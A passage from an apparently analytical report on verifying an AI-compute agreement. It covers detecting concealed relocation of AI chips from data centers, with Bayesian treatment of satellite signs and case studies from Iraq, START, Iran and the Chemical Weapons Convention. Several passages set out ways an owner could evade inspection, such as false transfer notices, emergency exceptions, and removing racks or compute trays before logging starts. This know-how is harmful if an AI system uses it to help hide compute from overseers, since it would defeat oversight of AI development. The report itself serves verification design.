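In another case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through an intermediary. They argued that the intermediary lacked the capacity to store or use what it had bought. Investigators of a concealed relocation could apply the same test to any building the owner named as the destination, by checking whether it had enough space, power and cooling for the missing racks. The allegations became public long after the US government had put a hold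 on shipments to the intermediary, so outside analysts might not learn of such evidence until the hidden chips had finished a training run.

Smugglers also leave traces that a state moving its own hardware could avoid. They have to get chips across a border and find buyers. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so dealers there can advertise openly, and reporters found more than 70 dealers in 2024. A state that trucked its own racks to another building in the same country would not need a customs declaration or a dealer.

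## Telling concealment from ordinary industrial work

Operators often move equipment for ordinary reasons, such as replacing old servers, repairing chillers, adding halls, selling buildings or going bankrupt. These events can produce the same trucks, cold halls and missing machinery as a concealed removal, and they are far more common. An analyst therefore has to ask how much more probable the evidence would be if the owner were hiding something than if the activity were ordinary.

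### Six ordinary explanations

The entries in this table are untested inferences from how each kind of work would proceed.

| Ordinary explanation | Observations that favor it over concealment | Observations that favor concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware refresh | New racks arrive within weeks; the hall warms up again; a recycler or reseller receives the old servers | Nothing arrives; the hall stays cold; nobody can say who took the servers |
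| Repair | A few vehicles come; crews work on chillers or the substation; heat returns without deliveries | Dozens of loads leave; the outdoor equipment is untouched |
| Expansion | The owner filed permits earlier; new foundations and generators appear; trucks use the construction gate | Trucks use the docks of finished halls; no new building or power supply follows |
| Bankruptcy | Court filings and layoffs come first; creditors sell the chillers and generators too | The owner is solvent and keeps paying for guards and maintenance |
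| Sale of the hardware | The buyer confirms the deal; the racks turn up at its site with matching serial numbers | The buyer lacks the space or power to run what it supposedly bought |
| Security work | Crews build fences and guard posts; the halls stay as warm as before | A screen goes up around the dock shortly before a hall goes cold |

A hardware refresh is the hardest of these to tell from a concealed removal, because the outgoing vehicle traffic is identical. The analyst has to look at what arrives afterwards, which can also mislead. Late deliveries could leave an honest owner's hall empty for months, and a dishonest owner could refill the hall with old servers of little value.

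Bankruptcy and concealment can also occur together. Even if a liquidator genuinely sells racks to many small buyers, some of the chips may end up with someone who never registers them.

What counts as normal also differs between countries. The Federation of American Scientists warns that its descriptions of data center equipment are guidelines drawn mostly from American sites. In hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors, so an analyst used to American sites could wrongly conclude that it was missing.

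Ordinary-looking truck traffic can be much more suspicious when it follows an inspection request. If an owner refreshes a site once every four years, the chance that a refresh starts in the week after an unrelated request is about 0.5 percent. If an owner with something to hide has a 50 percent chance of starting a removal that week, a surge of trucks is about 100 times more probable with concealment than without it.

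But honest owners may also react to a request, perhaps by tidying a yard or shipping out a customer's confidential equipment. If 5 percent of them caused a surge this way, the ratio would fall from 100 to about 9. At Parchin, the timing was persuasive largely because the site had been quiet for years before the agency asked for access.

Activity at several sites at once is harder to interpret. An owner with ten sites, each refreshed every four years at a random time, would start two or more refreshes in the same week about once every 19 years. Among 50 such owners, this would happen two or three times a year. In practice it would happen more often, because operators tend to replace machines when a new generation of chips becomes available. If owners who aren't under suspicion show the same activity in the same month, a product launch is the better explanation.

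### Weighing a sign against the base rate

Analysts can combine the evidence with the base rate using Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of concealment divided by the probability of ordinary activity, before the analyst considers a new sign. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if hardware is being concealed than if the activity is ordinary. To turn odds into a probability, the analyst divides the odds by one plus the odds, so odds of 1 to 4 (0.25) are a probability of 20 percent.

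In a hypothetical agreement covering 500 declared sites, owners replace the hardware at each site every four years, so routine replacement causes a surge of trucks at 125 sites in a typical year. One more site has a surge because its owner is secretly removing hardware. The prior odds that a randomly chosen surge involves concealment are therefore 1 to 125.

The analyst then notices a sign that is 20 times more probable with concealment than without it (a likelihood ratio of 20), such as a hall that stays cold after the trucks have gone. This raises the odds of concealment to 20 to 125, a probability of about 14 percent, so the surge is still much more likely to be innocent.

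If the sign appears in 80 percent of removals and 4 percent of refreshes, it will appear on average in 0.8 removals and five refreshes a year. About six in seven investigations prompted by the sign would therefore be of ordinary refreshes.

If owners must give advance notice of a refresh, and honest notices explain 95 percent of the innocent surges, only 6.25 unexplained innocent surges remain each year. The prior odds of concealment for an unexplained surge are then 1 to 6.25, and the same sign raises the probability of concealment to about 76 percent, without any improvement in the satellites. The notices help as much as the sign does, because removing 95 percent of the innocent cases also multiplies the odds by 20.

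This depends on the violator not filing a notice. A false notice moves the removal into the group that the analyst has set aside.

| Invented case | Surges the analyst examines | Prior odds | Probability of concealment after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notices | All | 1 to 125 | 14% |
| Honest owners file notices; the violator does not | Without a notice | 1 to 6.25 | 76% |
| The violator files a false notice half the time | Without a notice | 0.5 to 6.25 | 62% |
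| The violator always files a false notice | Without a notice | 0 to 6.25 | 0% |
| The violator always files a false notice | With a notice | 1 to 118.75 | 14% |

In the worst case, every unexplained surge is innocent, and the analyst is back at 14 percent for the surges that notices explain. Notices therefore help only if somebody checks enough of them to make filing a false one risky.

The calculation also fails if the analyst multiplies the ratios of signs that tend to occur together. Suppose the ratio of 20 came from two signs that accompany every removal: a hall that stays cold for a month, which also happens in 20 percent of refreshes, and trucks at night, which also appear in 25 percent. If the signs were independent, both would appear in 5 percent of refreshes, which gives the ratio of 20.

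But an operator whose hall has been down for a month may bring in trucks at night to save time. If every refresh with a long shutdown also had night traffic, both signs would appear in 20 percent of refreshes. Their combined ratio would be only 5, which would lower the 76 percent to 44 percent.

The prior is also a guess. If owners tried a concealed removal once a decade instead of once a year, the 76 percent would fall to 24 percent. No one appears to have measured a likelihood ratio for any sign at a data center, so an analyst should calculate the result for a range of values.

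### Iraq's trucks, 2002–03

American analysts made several of these mistakes before the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly assessed with high confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons and had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents. They estimated the stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it produced in the previous year. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that it had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production.

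President Bush appointed a commission to find out what had gone wrong. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) attributes the chemical weapons error mainly to ambiguous satellite images. From March 2002, analysts had seen trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots. At about 11 sites, they noticed signs they associated with chemical weapons, including unusual security and, at one or more sites, freshly graded topsoil. The most important sign was a distinctive tanker, the Samarra-type truck, which Iraq had regularly used with chemical weapons shipments in the late 1980s and during the 1991 Gulf War.

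The analysts drew three conclusions from these trucks. They took the tankers to mean that the shipments contained chemical weapons. They thought the number of shipments suggested that Iraq had distributed the weapons to its forces, and they inferred from this that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

The WMD Commission criticized them for not carrying the uncertainty of each step into the next. If each of the three steps had an 80 percent chance of being right, assuming the steps before it were right, the chance that all three were right would be 51 percent. The argument also failed if the tankers had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

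The trucks became part of the public case for war. In *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, Powell (2003) showed images of the munitions depot at Taji. He said that four of the 15 bunkers in one image held chemical munitions, and that a security post and a "decontamination vehicle" beside one of them were sure signs of this. In a second image, dated 22 December 2002, the post and the vehicle were gone and UN inspectors were arriving. Powell said this raised the suspicion that someone had warned Iraq.

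Powell made a similar argument about al-Musayyib, where a satellite photographed cargo trucks and another decontamination vehicle in May 2002. By July, crews had bulldozed the area and removed the topsoil, which he described as an effort to hide chemical traces. He said a human source had confirmed the movement of chemical weapons there.

Powell also relied on timing and on activity at several sites at once. He showed a line of trucks at a site linked to biological weapons on 25 November, two days before inspections resumed, and said that such a convoy almost never appeared there. He claimed to have seen similar "house cleaning" at close to 30 sites. He acknowledged that the United States did not know precisely what the Iraqis were moving, but asked why Iraq would move anything just then if it had nothing to hide.

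State Department analysts had already given Powell an ordinary explanation for the vehicle. The Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell’s U.N. Speech on Iraq* quotes their warning that Iraq had offered a possibly plausible account, an exercise in which crews moved conventional explosives. The analysts added that a water truck was common at such an event. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *State Dept. warned of errors in case-for-war speech*, a memo of 31 January listed 38 claims the analysts objected to. The speechwriters removed or changed 28 of them but kept the claim about a decontamination vehicle.

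Nine days after the speech, the head of the UN inspectors noted that the two images of the depot were taken several weeks apart (Blix, 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). Iraq had declared the site and would have expected an inspection. Blix thought the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

The gap between the images matters because if a tanker stood by the bunker on a quarter of all days, a later image would show no tanker three times out of four, whether or not inspectors were coming. To show that the tanker had left because of the inspection, Powell would have needed images from the days just before 22 December and from ordinary weeks.

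Blix also said that his inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections without notice and had found no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any in advance. Some inspections based on intelligence had found conventional munitions instead of banned weapons. Iraq was moving the conventional munitions around the country, so a truck at a depot had an obvious innocent explanation.

Iraq denied everything, and its ambassador to the UN, Aldouri (2003), called Powell's evidence fabrications and lies. The denial gave analysts little information, because Iraq would probably have issued it whether or not it had the weapons. A sign that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

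Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion focused on the two of the 11 truck sites with the strongest signs of chemical shipments, and found no chemical munitions at either. The US agency that analyzes satellite images then reviewed its pictures of al-Musayyib, using the inspections and interviews with former commanders. According to the WMD Commission, the agency concluded that the trucks had been doing conventional maintenance and supply work, and that graded soil could also be routine. The commission added that analysts should have considered whether the tankers carried water or stood by to fight fires.

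UN inspectors did find six unfilled chemical rocket warheads at Taji in January 2003, according to the Iraq Survey Group. These were evidence of old weapons that Iraq had failed to declare, but not of chemical agent in the bunkers or of new production.

The human sources did not provide the independent support that the images needed. The WMD Commission found that US agencies had rated none of the reports of renewed large-scale production as highly reliable and only six as moderately reliable. One source turned out to be a fabricator. A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from confidence about biological weapons, which rested heavily on a single defector. Both judgments therefore depended partly on the same defector, although they looked like separate evidence of a hidden program.

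*WMD Powell Conclusions*, from a Senate committee's 2004 report, found that much of the information the CIA supplied or cleared for Powell's speech was overstated, misleading or incorrect. This finding does not establish what the trucks carried at each of the nearly 30 sites. Some were missile sites, and Iraq was developing missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit. But apparent cleanups at many sites at once, just before inspections, were not reliable evidence of a chemical stockpile.

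### Correcting for the number of looks

The analysts had also seen an apparent increase in truck activity from March 2002, the month the United States expanded its imaging of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites. Imaging of Iraq's suspected weapons programs more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, and the WMD Commission found that some analysts did not know about the change. It concluded that the apparent increase in truck activity may have come at least partly from taking more pictures.

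The effect is simple to calculate. If a satellite photographs a site n times, and each image has a probability p of showing a truck, the expected number of images with a truck is

k = np

Doubling the number of usable images, n, doubles the number of truck sightings, k, even if the trucks come and go as before. To compare two periods, the analyst should therefore compare the sightings per usable image, k₁/n₁ and k₂/n₂.

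Suppose trucks appear in 4 of 50 images one year and 14 of 120 the next. The count has more than tripled, but the rate has risen only from 8 to about 12 percent. If nothing had changed at the site, the second year, with 120 of the 170 images, would on average have 12.7 of the 18 sightings, so 14 is well within normal variation.

Claims that something has never happened before need the same correction, because each extra image raises the chance of at least one sighting. If trucks are present 2 percent of the time, monthly images have about a 22 percent chance of showing them at least once in a year, and weekly images about 65 percent. An analyst who switched from monthly to weekly images could easily mistake routine truck visits for the first in years.

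Dividing by the number of images works only if the images in both periods are comparable. If analysts order extra images when an informant reports trucks, the share of images showing trucks will rise even if the usual traffic hasn't changed. The correction also requires earlier images, and satellites had not regularly photographed Al-Musayyib before March 2002. The trucks seen there might have been new or have been coming for years.

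A verifier could make the same error with data centers. Many states would probably order more images once an agreement took effect, so they would see more trucks at almost every site. They could avoid the error by recording every usable image, including those that show no activity, and by starting regular imaging well before the agreement takes effect.

### The trucks at Al Qa'qaa

In October 2004, a dispute broke out over whether explosives missing from Al Qa'qaa, a munitions complex south of Baghdad, had disappeared before or after American troops reached the site on 3 April 2003. Albright and Hinderstein (2004) put the loss at about 330 tonnes, including 125 tonnes from a second depot under the same administration. Nine bunkers at Al Qa'qaa had held 194.7 tonnes of HMX, a powerful explosive, under IAEA seals that were still intact in early March 2003.

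The Pentagon released an image from 17 March 2003, three days before the invasion, showing a large tractor-trailer with white containers and a smaller truck behind it outside one of the bunkers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Tries to Account for Missing Explosives*, officials said the trucks did not appear in images from days before and after, but did not release those images. They argued that the picture proved Iraqis had been active at the site after the inspectors left.

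The U.S. military's image of trucks at Al-Qaqaa proved little more than that they were there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Al Qa Qaa Explosive Storage Complex* passes on an analysis that compared the image with commercial pictures and an IAEA map, and found that the trucks were not at any of the nine HMX bunkers. Albright and Hinderstein say the bunker in the picture contained finished rockets. Fox News' *U.S. Military Releases Al-Qaqaa Image* reports that senior officials refused to speculate about what the trucks were doing. The Record-Courier reports that the Pentagon's spokesman said the picture did not show what had happened to the explosives.

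Even if the tractor-trailer in the image had carried 20 tonnes of HMX, that would have been only about a tenth of what was under seal. An earlier trip could have taken more, but nobody has published an image of one.

Evidence from the ground was more useful. On 18 April 2003, a Minnesota television crew filmed American soldiers cutting a seal on a bunker and finding explosives inside. David Kay, a former chief weapons inspector, told CNN that this was strong evidence that at least one bunker still held its HMX weeks after the war began. Soldiers who had been at the site later described looting. The Los Angeles Times' *Soldiers Describe Looting of Explosives* (2004) reports that Iraqis loaded explosives into pickup trucks while about a dozen American troops tried to guard the whole complex. The Seattle Times' *Explosives in Iraq were looted, soldiers say* (2004) quotes a soldier who saw at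 least 100 vehicles waiting for his unit to leave.

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld doubted that looters could have taken so much without American forces noticing. Colonel David Perkins, whose brigade was the first to reach the site, told reporters that US convoys had filled the only good road for weeks. But looters could have moved all 194.7 tonnes of HMX without a line of heavy trucks, using 100 pickups that each carried half a tonne and made four trips.

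That calculation shows only that looting was possible. An American unit had also removed and destroyed about 250 tons of munitions on 13 April, and the Pentagon could not say whether any of the missing explosives were among them. Albright and Hinderstein found at least four of the nine HMX bunkers still standing in an image from November 2003. Air strikes had therefore not destroyed the contents of every sealed bunker, but the image could not show who had emptied those four, or when.

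Iraq had removed HMX from Al Qa'qaa once before. When inspectors returned in late 2002 after four years away, 32 tonnes that had been under seal were gone. Iraq said it had used the explosive in industry because bombing had destroyed its nitric acid plant in 1998 and it could not make more for a time. Albright and Hinderstein report that the IAEA accepted this as credible. Inspectors noticed the loss without images of trucks because they knew exactly how much had been under seal. They then judged Iraq's explanation against what they knew of its industry.

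### Checking an analyst's judgment

Intelligence agencies teach several methods for avoiding the errors made over Iraq. In analysis of competing hypotheses, which the former CIA officer Richards Heuer developed, the analyst writes possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every explanation, however dramatic it looks, and rejects explanations based on the evidence against them. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on one or two items and lists future observations that would change it.

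If analysts had made such a table for the Iraqi trucks, they would have seen that most of the evidence fitted both chemical and conventional munitions. A tanker could hold decontamination fluid or water for fires, guards protect both kinds of weapon, and crews level ground for many reasons. The analysts would also have seen how much the case for chemical munitions depended on the tankers.

Tests of the method have been less encouraging. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable answer. Those who had learned to use competing hypotheses were better than the others at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged the analysts' answers,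 the average error fell by 61 percent.

One laboratory problem can't show how well the method works on real satellite images. The method may still be worth using to make analysts write down the innocent explanations, but a verifier should not assume that a completed table makes a conclusion more accurate. There is better evidence for asking several analysts to estimate probabilities separately and averaging their answers.

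Blind review guards against a different problem, people's tendency to see what they expect. A second analyst examines the images without knowing which site is under suspicion or when the alleged removal happened. For a data center, a supervisor could mix images from the suspicious week with images from nine ordinary weeks and ask the analyst which week stands out. If nothing distinguished the suspicious week, one analyst would pick it by chance one time in ten, and two analysts working separately would both pick it one time in a hundred. A correct choice would show that the week was unusual, but not that the owner was hiding anything.

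The best-known evidence for blinding comes from fingerprint analysis. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged a match years earlier, but told them that the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called them a match. The sample is tiny, but the result shows that misleading context can change how experts read the same marks. Satellite analysts need some context, such as a site's usual traffic, so a sensible procedure would record their judgment before and after they receive it.

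Along with the probability of a conclusion, analysts should state their confidence level, which describes how good the evidence is. An analyst might report a 14 percent chance of concealment with low confidence because nobody has tested the likelihood ratio. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) examined more than 800,000 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them into a few broad categories made them less accurate, which favors using numbers over words such as "probably".

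Stating a confidence level does not fix bad evidence, though. In the October 2002 assessment, intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons while admitting that they had little specific information about the stockpile. Two months later, the CIA reported low confidence in the agencies' ability to monitor the chemical program, according to the WMD Commission. That low confidence was a good reason to doubt the earlier judgment.

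### False alarms and misses

How much evidence a verifier needs depends on what it plans to do. Let F be the cost of acting against an innocent owner and M the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of concealment, p, is greater than

F / (F + M)

A new satellite image costs at most a few thousand dollars and can be bought without accusing anyone, so even a 1 percent probability of a removal may justify buying one. If missing a removal would be 19 times as bad as a needless inspection, the threshold for an inspection is 5 percent, and the 14 percent in the invented example is enough. If punishing an innocent state would be four times as bad as missing a removal, the threshold for sanctions is 80 percent, and even the 76 percent is too low.

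These ratios are political judgments, and states will disagree about them. A needless inspection can expose trade secrets or military information and interrupt expensive computing. In the invented example, inspecting every site that showed the sign would lead to about five needless inspections a year without notices, and one every four years with honest notices. Frequent false alarms could also lead staff to ignore real alarms and give an owner a respectable excuse for refusing the next inspection request.

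The Iraqi case shows that a false alarm can do much more harm when governments use it to justify force. But analysts also had reason to fear missing a real weapons program. In 1991, as Powell reminded the Security Council, inspectors first searched Iraq's main nuclear facilities and found no evidence of a weapons program, but a defector then helped expose a large one. The WMD Commission considered it sensible for analysts to believe that Iraq still had some chemical weapons capability, but thought they were wrong to claim that the images showed renewed production.

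How serious it is to miss a removal at a data center depends on the limit the agreement sets. Scher and colleagues propose a strict ban that 1,000 hidden H100s could break in less than two weeks, so a verifier that waited a month for better evidence could be too late. Under *A Narrow Path*, the same chips would need decades to break the limit, so the verifier could spend several months collecting images and questioning the owner before accusing anyone.

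## Declarations, notices and inspections that test a suspicion

Forty truckloads leaving a data center prove very little if the owner may move its hardware at any time. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require the owner's government to announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance. If it had announced nothing, an observer would only need to show that the trucks carried AI chips, because the unannounced move would itself be a breach, whatever the owner's reasons.

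Arms control treaties use rules that make suspicions testable in this way. The parties count what they have at the start, so inspectors know how many items to expect at each site. They notify each other of movements and give each item a unique identifier, so nobody can present the same item at two sites. Inspectors may attach seals that nobody can open without leaving visible damage. The parties also promise not to hide anything from each other's satellites.

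### Missile launchers on display

START I, signed in 1991, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. Some of their missiles were on launchers that could move by road or rail. These launchers raised much the same problem as server racks, since a launcher counted at one base in satellite images could be gone the next day.

Each side had to keep its road-mobile launchers in restricted areas of at most 5 square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers in each. It could not have shelter space there for more launchers than it had declared.

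Launchers could move to another base only with notice. Under the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, at least 24 hours before the launchers left, a party had to announce their number, their origin and destination, and the date. Within 48 hours of their arrival, it had to report the identifier of each missile. If the launchers had travelled by road outside their usual deployment area, it also had to give their position at least once every four days.

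An analyst who saw a launcher on a road could therefore compare the sighting with a notice the other side should already have sent. The check was much slower for missiles that were not on launchers. A party could report the journey of such missiles up to 48 hours after it ended, and the journey could last 30 days, so an analyst might wait 32 days to learn whether it was declared.

START I also let each side ask the other to display its launchers. Within 12 hours of a request, the other side had to open the shelter roofs, move the launchers at least halfway out, and leave them there until 18 hours after the request. This gave satellites at least six hours to count them, and the requesting side could time its request to match its satellites' passes. Each side could make up to seven requests a year, with no more than two for the same base.

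If a restricted area was supposed to hold nine launchers and a satellite saw eight, the other side should already have given notice of the ninth. The display did not rule out cheating, because a crew might drive a missing launcher back within 12 hours, and a satellite could not read the identifier on its missile. Inspectors therefore also visited bases, and each side could make 15 inspections a year to check updated data or suspect sites.

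Each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, and not to use concealment that would impede them. The ban on concealment did not apply to existing cover practices at missile bases or to shelters that protected weapons from the weather. If a compute restriction had the same weather exception, an owner could put a canopy over a loading dock and claim it was there to keep off rain.

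A larger gap came from "operational dispersals", in which a party sent its forces out of their bases and could suspend most notices, inspections and displays. START I did not limit how often dispersals could happen or how long they could last. Military commanders would hardly have accepted a rule that told an enemy where their missiles were in a crisis. Scher and colleagues include a narrower exception for AI chips. In a safety or security emergency, a party could transfer chips first and notify the agreement's technical body as soon as practicable. The body would then verify the transfer, but a party that was cheating would have an obvious reason to declare an emergency.

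New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, replaced these arrangements in 2011 with simpler and cheaper ones. It kept the shared database, the notices and the ban on concealment, but its articles did not include the open display of launchers. Inspectors could read identifiers on submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers as well as land-based missiles.

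Under one of its articles, a party that decided its own actions might "lead to ambiguous situations" had to take steps to prevent a misunderstanding, such as giving information in advance. A duty like this would suit an honest data center owner that had to clear a hall after a flood, for example. But it would not constrain a dishonest owner, because it depended on the party's own judgment.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing its main limits informally. Sobhan (2026), in *New START*, notes that this left the two countries with no limits on their nuclear stockpiles for the first time in decades.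 Verification rules this detailed took decades to develop, and they depend on the continued consent of both sides.

Open display would be hard to copy at a data center, because the owner can't move hundreds of connected racks outdoors for a few hours. A verifier could instead ask for something easier, such as opening every trailer on the site within a few hours, or switching one hall off and on again while a thermal satellite passes overhead. Nobody appears to have tested either idea. The thermal test would also have a serious weakness, because electric heaters could produce the same signal as servers.

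### Iraq's magnets, June 1991

After its defeat in the Gulf War, Iraq had to let inspectors from the IAEA and a UN special commission examine its weapons programs. It had not declared its calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. In June 1991, intelligence from satellite images led the inspectors to a barracks at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, where Iraqi crews were handling suspicious equipment.

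Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors into the suspicious part of the barracks on 23 June. From outside, the inspectors could see workers with forklifts, cranes and trucks. The officials refused again on 25 June, and when they opened the area on 26 June, the equipment was gone.

On 28 June, the inspectors arrived without notice at a military transport site near Fallujah, where they believed the equipment was now. Guards kept them out again, but this time the inspectors saw and photographed trucks leaving with their loads, and kept photographing even after Iraqi soldiers fired shots into the air. Specialists recognized parts of calutron magnets in the photographs.

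The Security Council condemned the obstruction that day and sent the heads of the IAEA and the special commission to Baghdad. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large uranium enrichment program that included calutrons, and it later showed inspectors equipment that it had damaged and buried. In August, about two months after the convoy, the Security Council passed Resolution 707, which demanded that Iraq stop moving or destroying relevant equipment without giving notice and getting the special commission's consent. Had this rule been in force earlier, the convoy would have been a clear breach in itself.

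Three days were enough to empty the barracks. The inspectors succeeded at Fallujah because they reached the exit while the trucks were still leaving and because the cargo was large, distinctive and poorly covered. If the convoy had carried server racks in closed trailers, the photographs would not have shown the cargo.

Iraq had also just lost a war and faced the threat of more strikes. That pressure probably did as much as the photographs to produce the July declaration, and inspectors could not count on similar pressure against a major power.

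### The containers at Turquzabad, 2018–25

On 27 September 2018, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran had kept nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran, and had already begun to remove it. The IAEA later reported signs in commercial satellite images that crews had dismantled some containers there in 2018 and taken others away intact.

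IAEA inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in February 2019, about five months after the speech. That November, the agency told its board that it had found particles of processed natural uranium at a place Iran had never declared. Later analysis also found particles with an altered mix of isotopes, a sign that some of the material had come from enrichment or a reactor.

Iran said it could not identify the origin of the particles and raised the possibility of sabotage by a third party. In 2022 the IAEA rejected its explanations as not technically credible. In a May 2025 report, the agency concluded that Iran had used Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 to store nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both, left over from an undeclared program. The following month, its board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.

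Inspectors had therefore established a great deal about a site that was empty when they arrived, but they could not determine where the intact containers had gone. The agency also could not determine whether the missing nuclear material had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden elsewhere.

Chips would leave no such particles at a data center, so without an earlier count of the chips, investigators could easily have only pictures of departing containers as evidence.

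### How long a state can keep inspectors waiting

In 2018, Iran was applying the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency access beyond a state's declared nuclear sites, normally with 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to enter another building there, two hours' notice can be enough. A long notice period therefore doesn't explain why inspectors were kept away from Turquzabad for five months. But a state can dispute a request, and the Protocol sets no deadline for resolving the dispute.

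The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a 24-day limit for settling disputes over IAEA access to suspicious undeclared sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the request to agree. If they failed, the dispute went to a commission made up of Iran, the European Union and the six countries that had negotiated with Iran. The commission had seven days to decide, with five of its eight votes being enough, and Iran then had three days to comply. The 24 days began only when the IAEA requested access, and the agency would normally have asked Iran for an explanation first.

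| Rule | Longest wait for access | Who can delay or block it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 24 hours after notice, if the state agrees | The state, by disputing the request |
| 2015 Iran deal, undeclared places | 24 days after the request | Iran, until five of eight commission members vote for access |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 120 hours after notice, if the team arrives on schedule | Three-quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours |
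| Scher and colleagues | 24 hours after the Executive Council approves | Any council member (at first, the United States and China) |

Critics said 24 days gave Iran time to remove the evidence. Netanyahu compared the rule to warning a drug dealer weeks before a search. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, warned that Iran could take out small equipment overnight and use the remaining time to lay new floors and repaint the walls. Albright, the former IAEA adviser, also worried that crews could thoroughly clean small sites within the deadline.

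The US government replied that uranium is extremely hard to clean up. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, said he was confident that inspectors would still find traces of nuclear work after a 24-day delay. Supporters added that intelligence agencies would watch the site during the delay, and that a fixed limit was better than the open-ended disputes possible under the Additional Protocol. They also pointed out that inspectors would have much faster access to Iran's declared nuclear sites.

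Earlier cases give some support to both sides. For months in 2003, Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. It also renovated the building, but the IAEA still found particles of enriched uranium there. At Lavizan-Shian, inspectors found no nuclear material after Iran demolished the site.

The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. Moniz claimed that inspectors would detect that somebody had handled uranium. Heinonen was warning about equipment, and a workshop that tested parts without uranium would leave no traces of it. The evidence at Turquzabad later supported both men to some extent, since uranium traces remained there after the containers were gone.

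For AI hardware, the critics have the better argument, because Moniz's reply depends on residue, and chips leave none. The delay would also give an owner ample time to break the strictest proposed ban with 1,000 hidden H100s. But if inspectors have a complete register of the serial numbers of the racks that belong in a hall, they can identify a missing rack as easily on day 24 as on day one, even if the owner has repainted the walls. A short deadline matters most for hardware that nobody has counted, and for stopping a removal before the owner can use the chips.

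### Watching the exits under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses the risk that someone will clear a site before inspectors get in. Any member can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any place it suspects on another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the Convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of the Council's members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.

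The state then has to record what leaves the site, and later the inspectors do this themselves. If the team arrives as early as the Convention allows and the state uses all the time it has, this exit monitoring works as follows.

1. **Hour 0.** The state learns which site the inspectors want to see.
2. **Hour 12.** The inspection team lands at an agreed airport or other point of entry.
3. **Hour 24.** The state has to start recording every land, air and water vehicle that leaves the site. It can use traffic logs, photographs or video.
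4. **Hour 48.** The team reaches the edge of the site and receives the state's records. It finds all the exits, begins its own logs and video, and may inspect departing vehicles.
5. **Hour 120.** The team gets into the site.

The state can limit what inspectors see inside a vehicle, for example to protect a trade secret, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected violation. Inspectors also have the right to go around the edge of the site under escort to check that nobody is using another exit.

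For chips, the first 24 hours are the weakest part of this procedure. A crew that had already packed 550 racks could send them out in 40 truckloads, at two an hour, within 20 hours, before anyone had to record license plates. A crew that started only at hour 0 would have a much harder time because it would also have to drain and disconnect the racks.

The Convention's ban on searching departing passenger vehicles would be another problem. That gap is tolerable when the concern is tonnes of chemicals. But a compute tray from a GB200 rack weighs roughly 26 kg and holds four chips, so a car could carry ten trays, or about 100 H100-equivalents, and ten trips would remove about 1,000. An agreement on chips would have to let inspectors search these vehicles.

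As of the most recent reporting, no state had ever used the challenge inspection procedure. The organization that runs the Convention has rehearsed it, but with cooperative hosts. Nobody knows whether a state with something to hide would keep honest exit logs for a day or let the team reach the gate on time. Governments may also have avoided the procedure because they consider a formal accusation too damaging. If so, the same could happen under a compute restriction.

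### Declarations and inspections for chips

Scher and colleagues borrow heavily from these treaties. Parties would register their AI chips and the connections between them, and update the registers at least every 90 days. Declared facilities would have to be accessible to inspectors, perhaps within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. Parties would also promise not to use deliberate concealment against each other's satellites.

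A register that is updated only every 90 days can't expose a removal quickly, so the rules on transfers matter more. Besides approving each transfer, the technical body could require chain-of-custody records, which list everyone who held the hardware between two points. For a transfer abroad, the sending and receiving states would both have to coordinate the route and receipt with the body.

Checking both ends of a transfer would make a false notice riskier. Suppose an owner announces the transfer of 550 racks and delivers only 540. Satellite images would show an approved convoy leaving on the right day. Only comparing serial numbers at the destination would reveal that ten racks, or about 1,820 H100-equivalents, had disappeared on the way.

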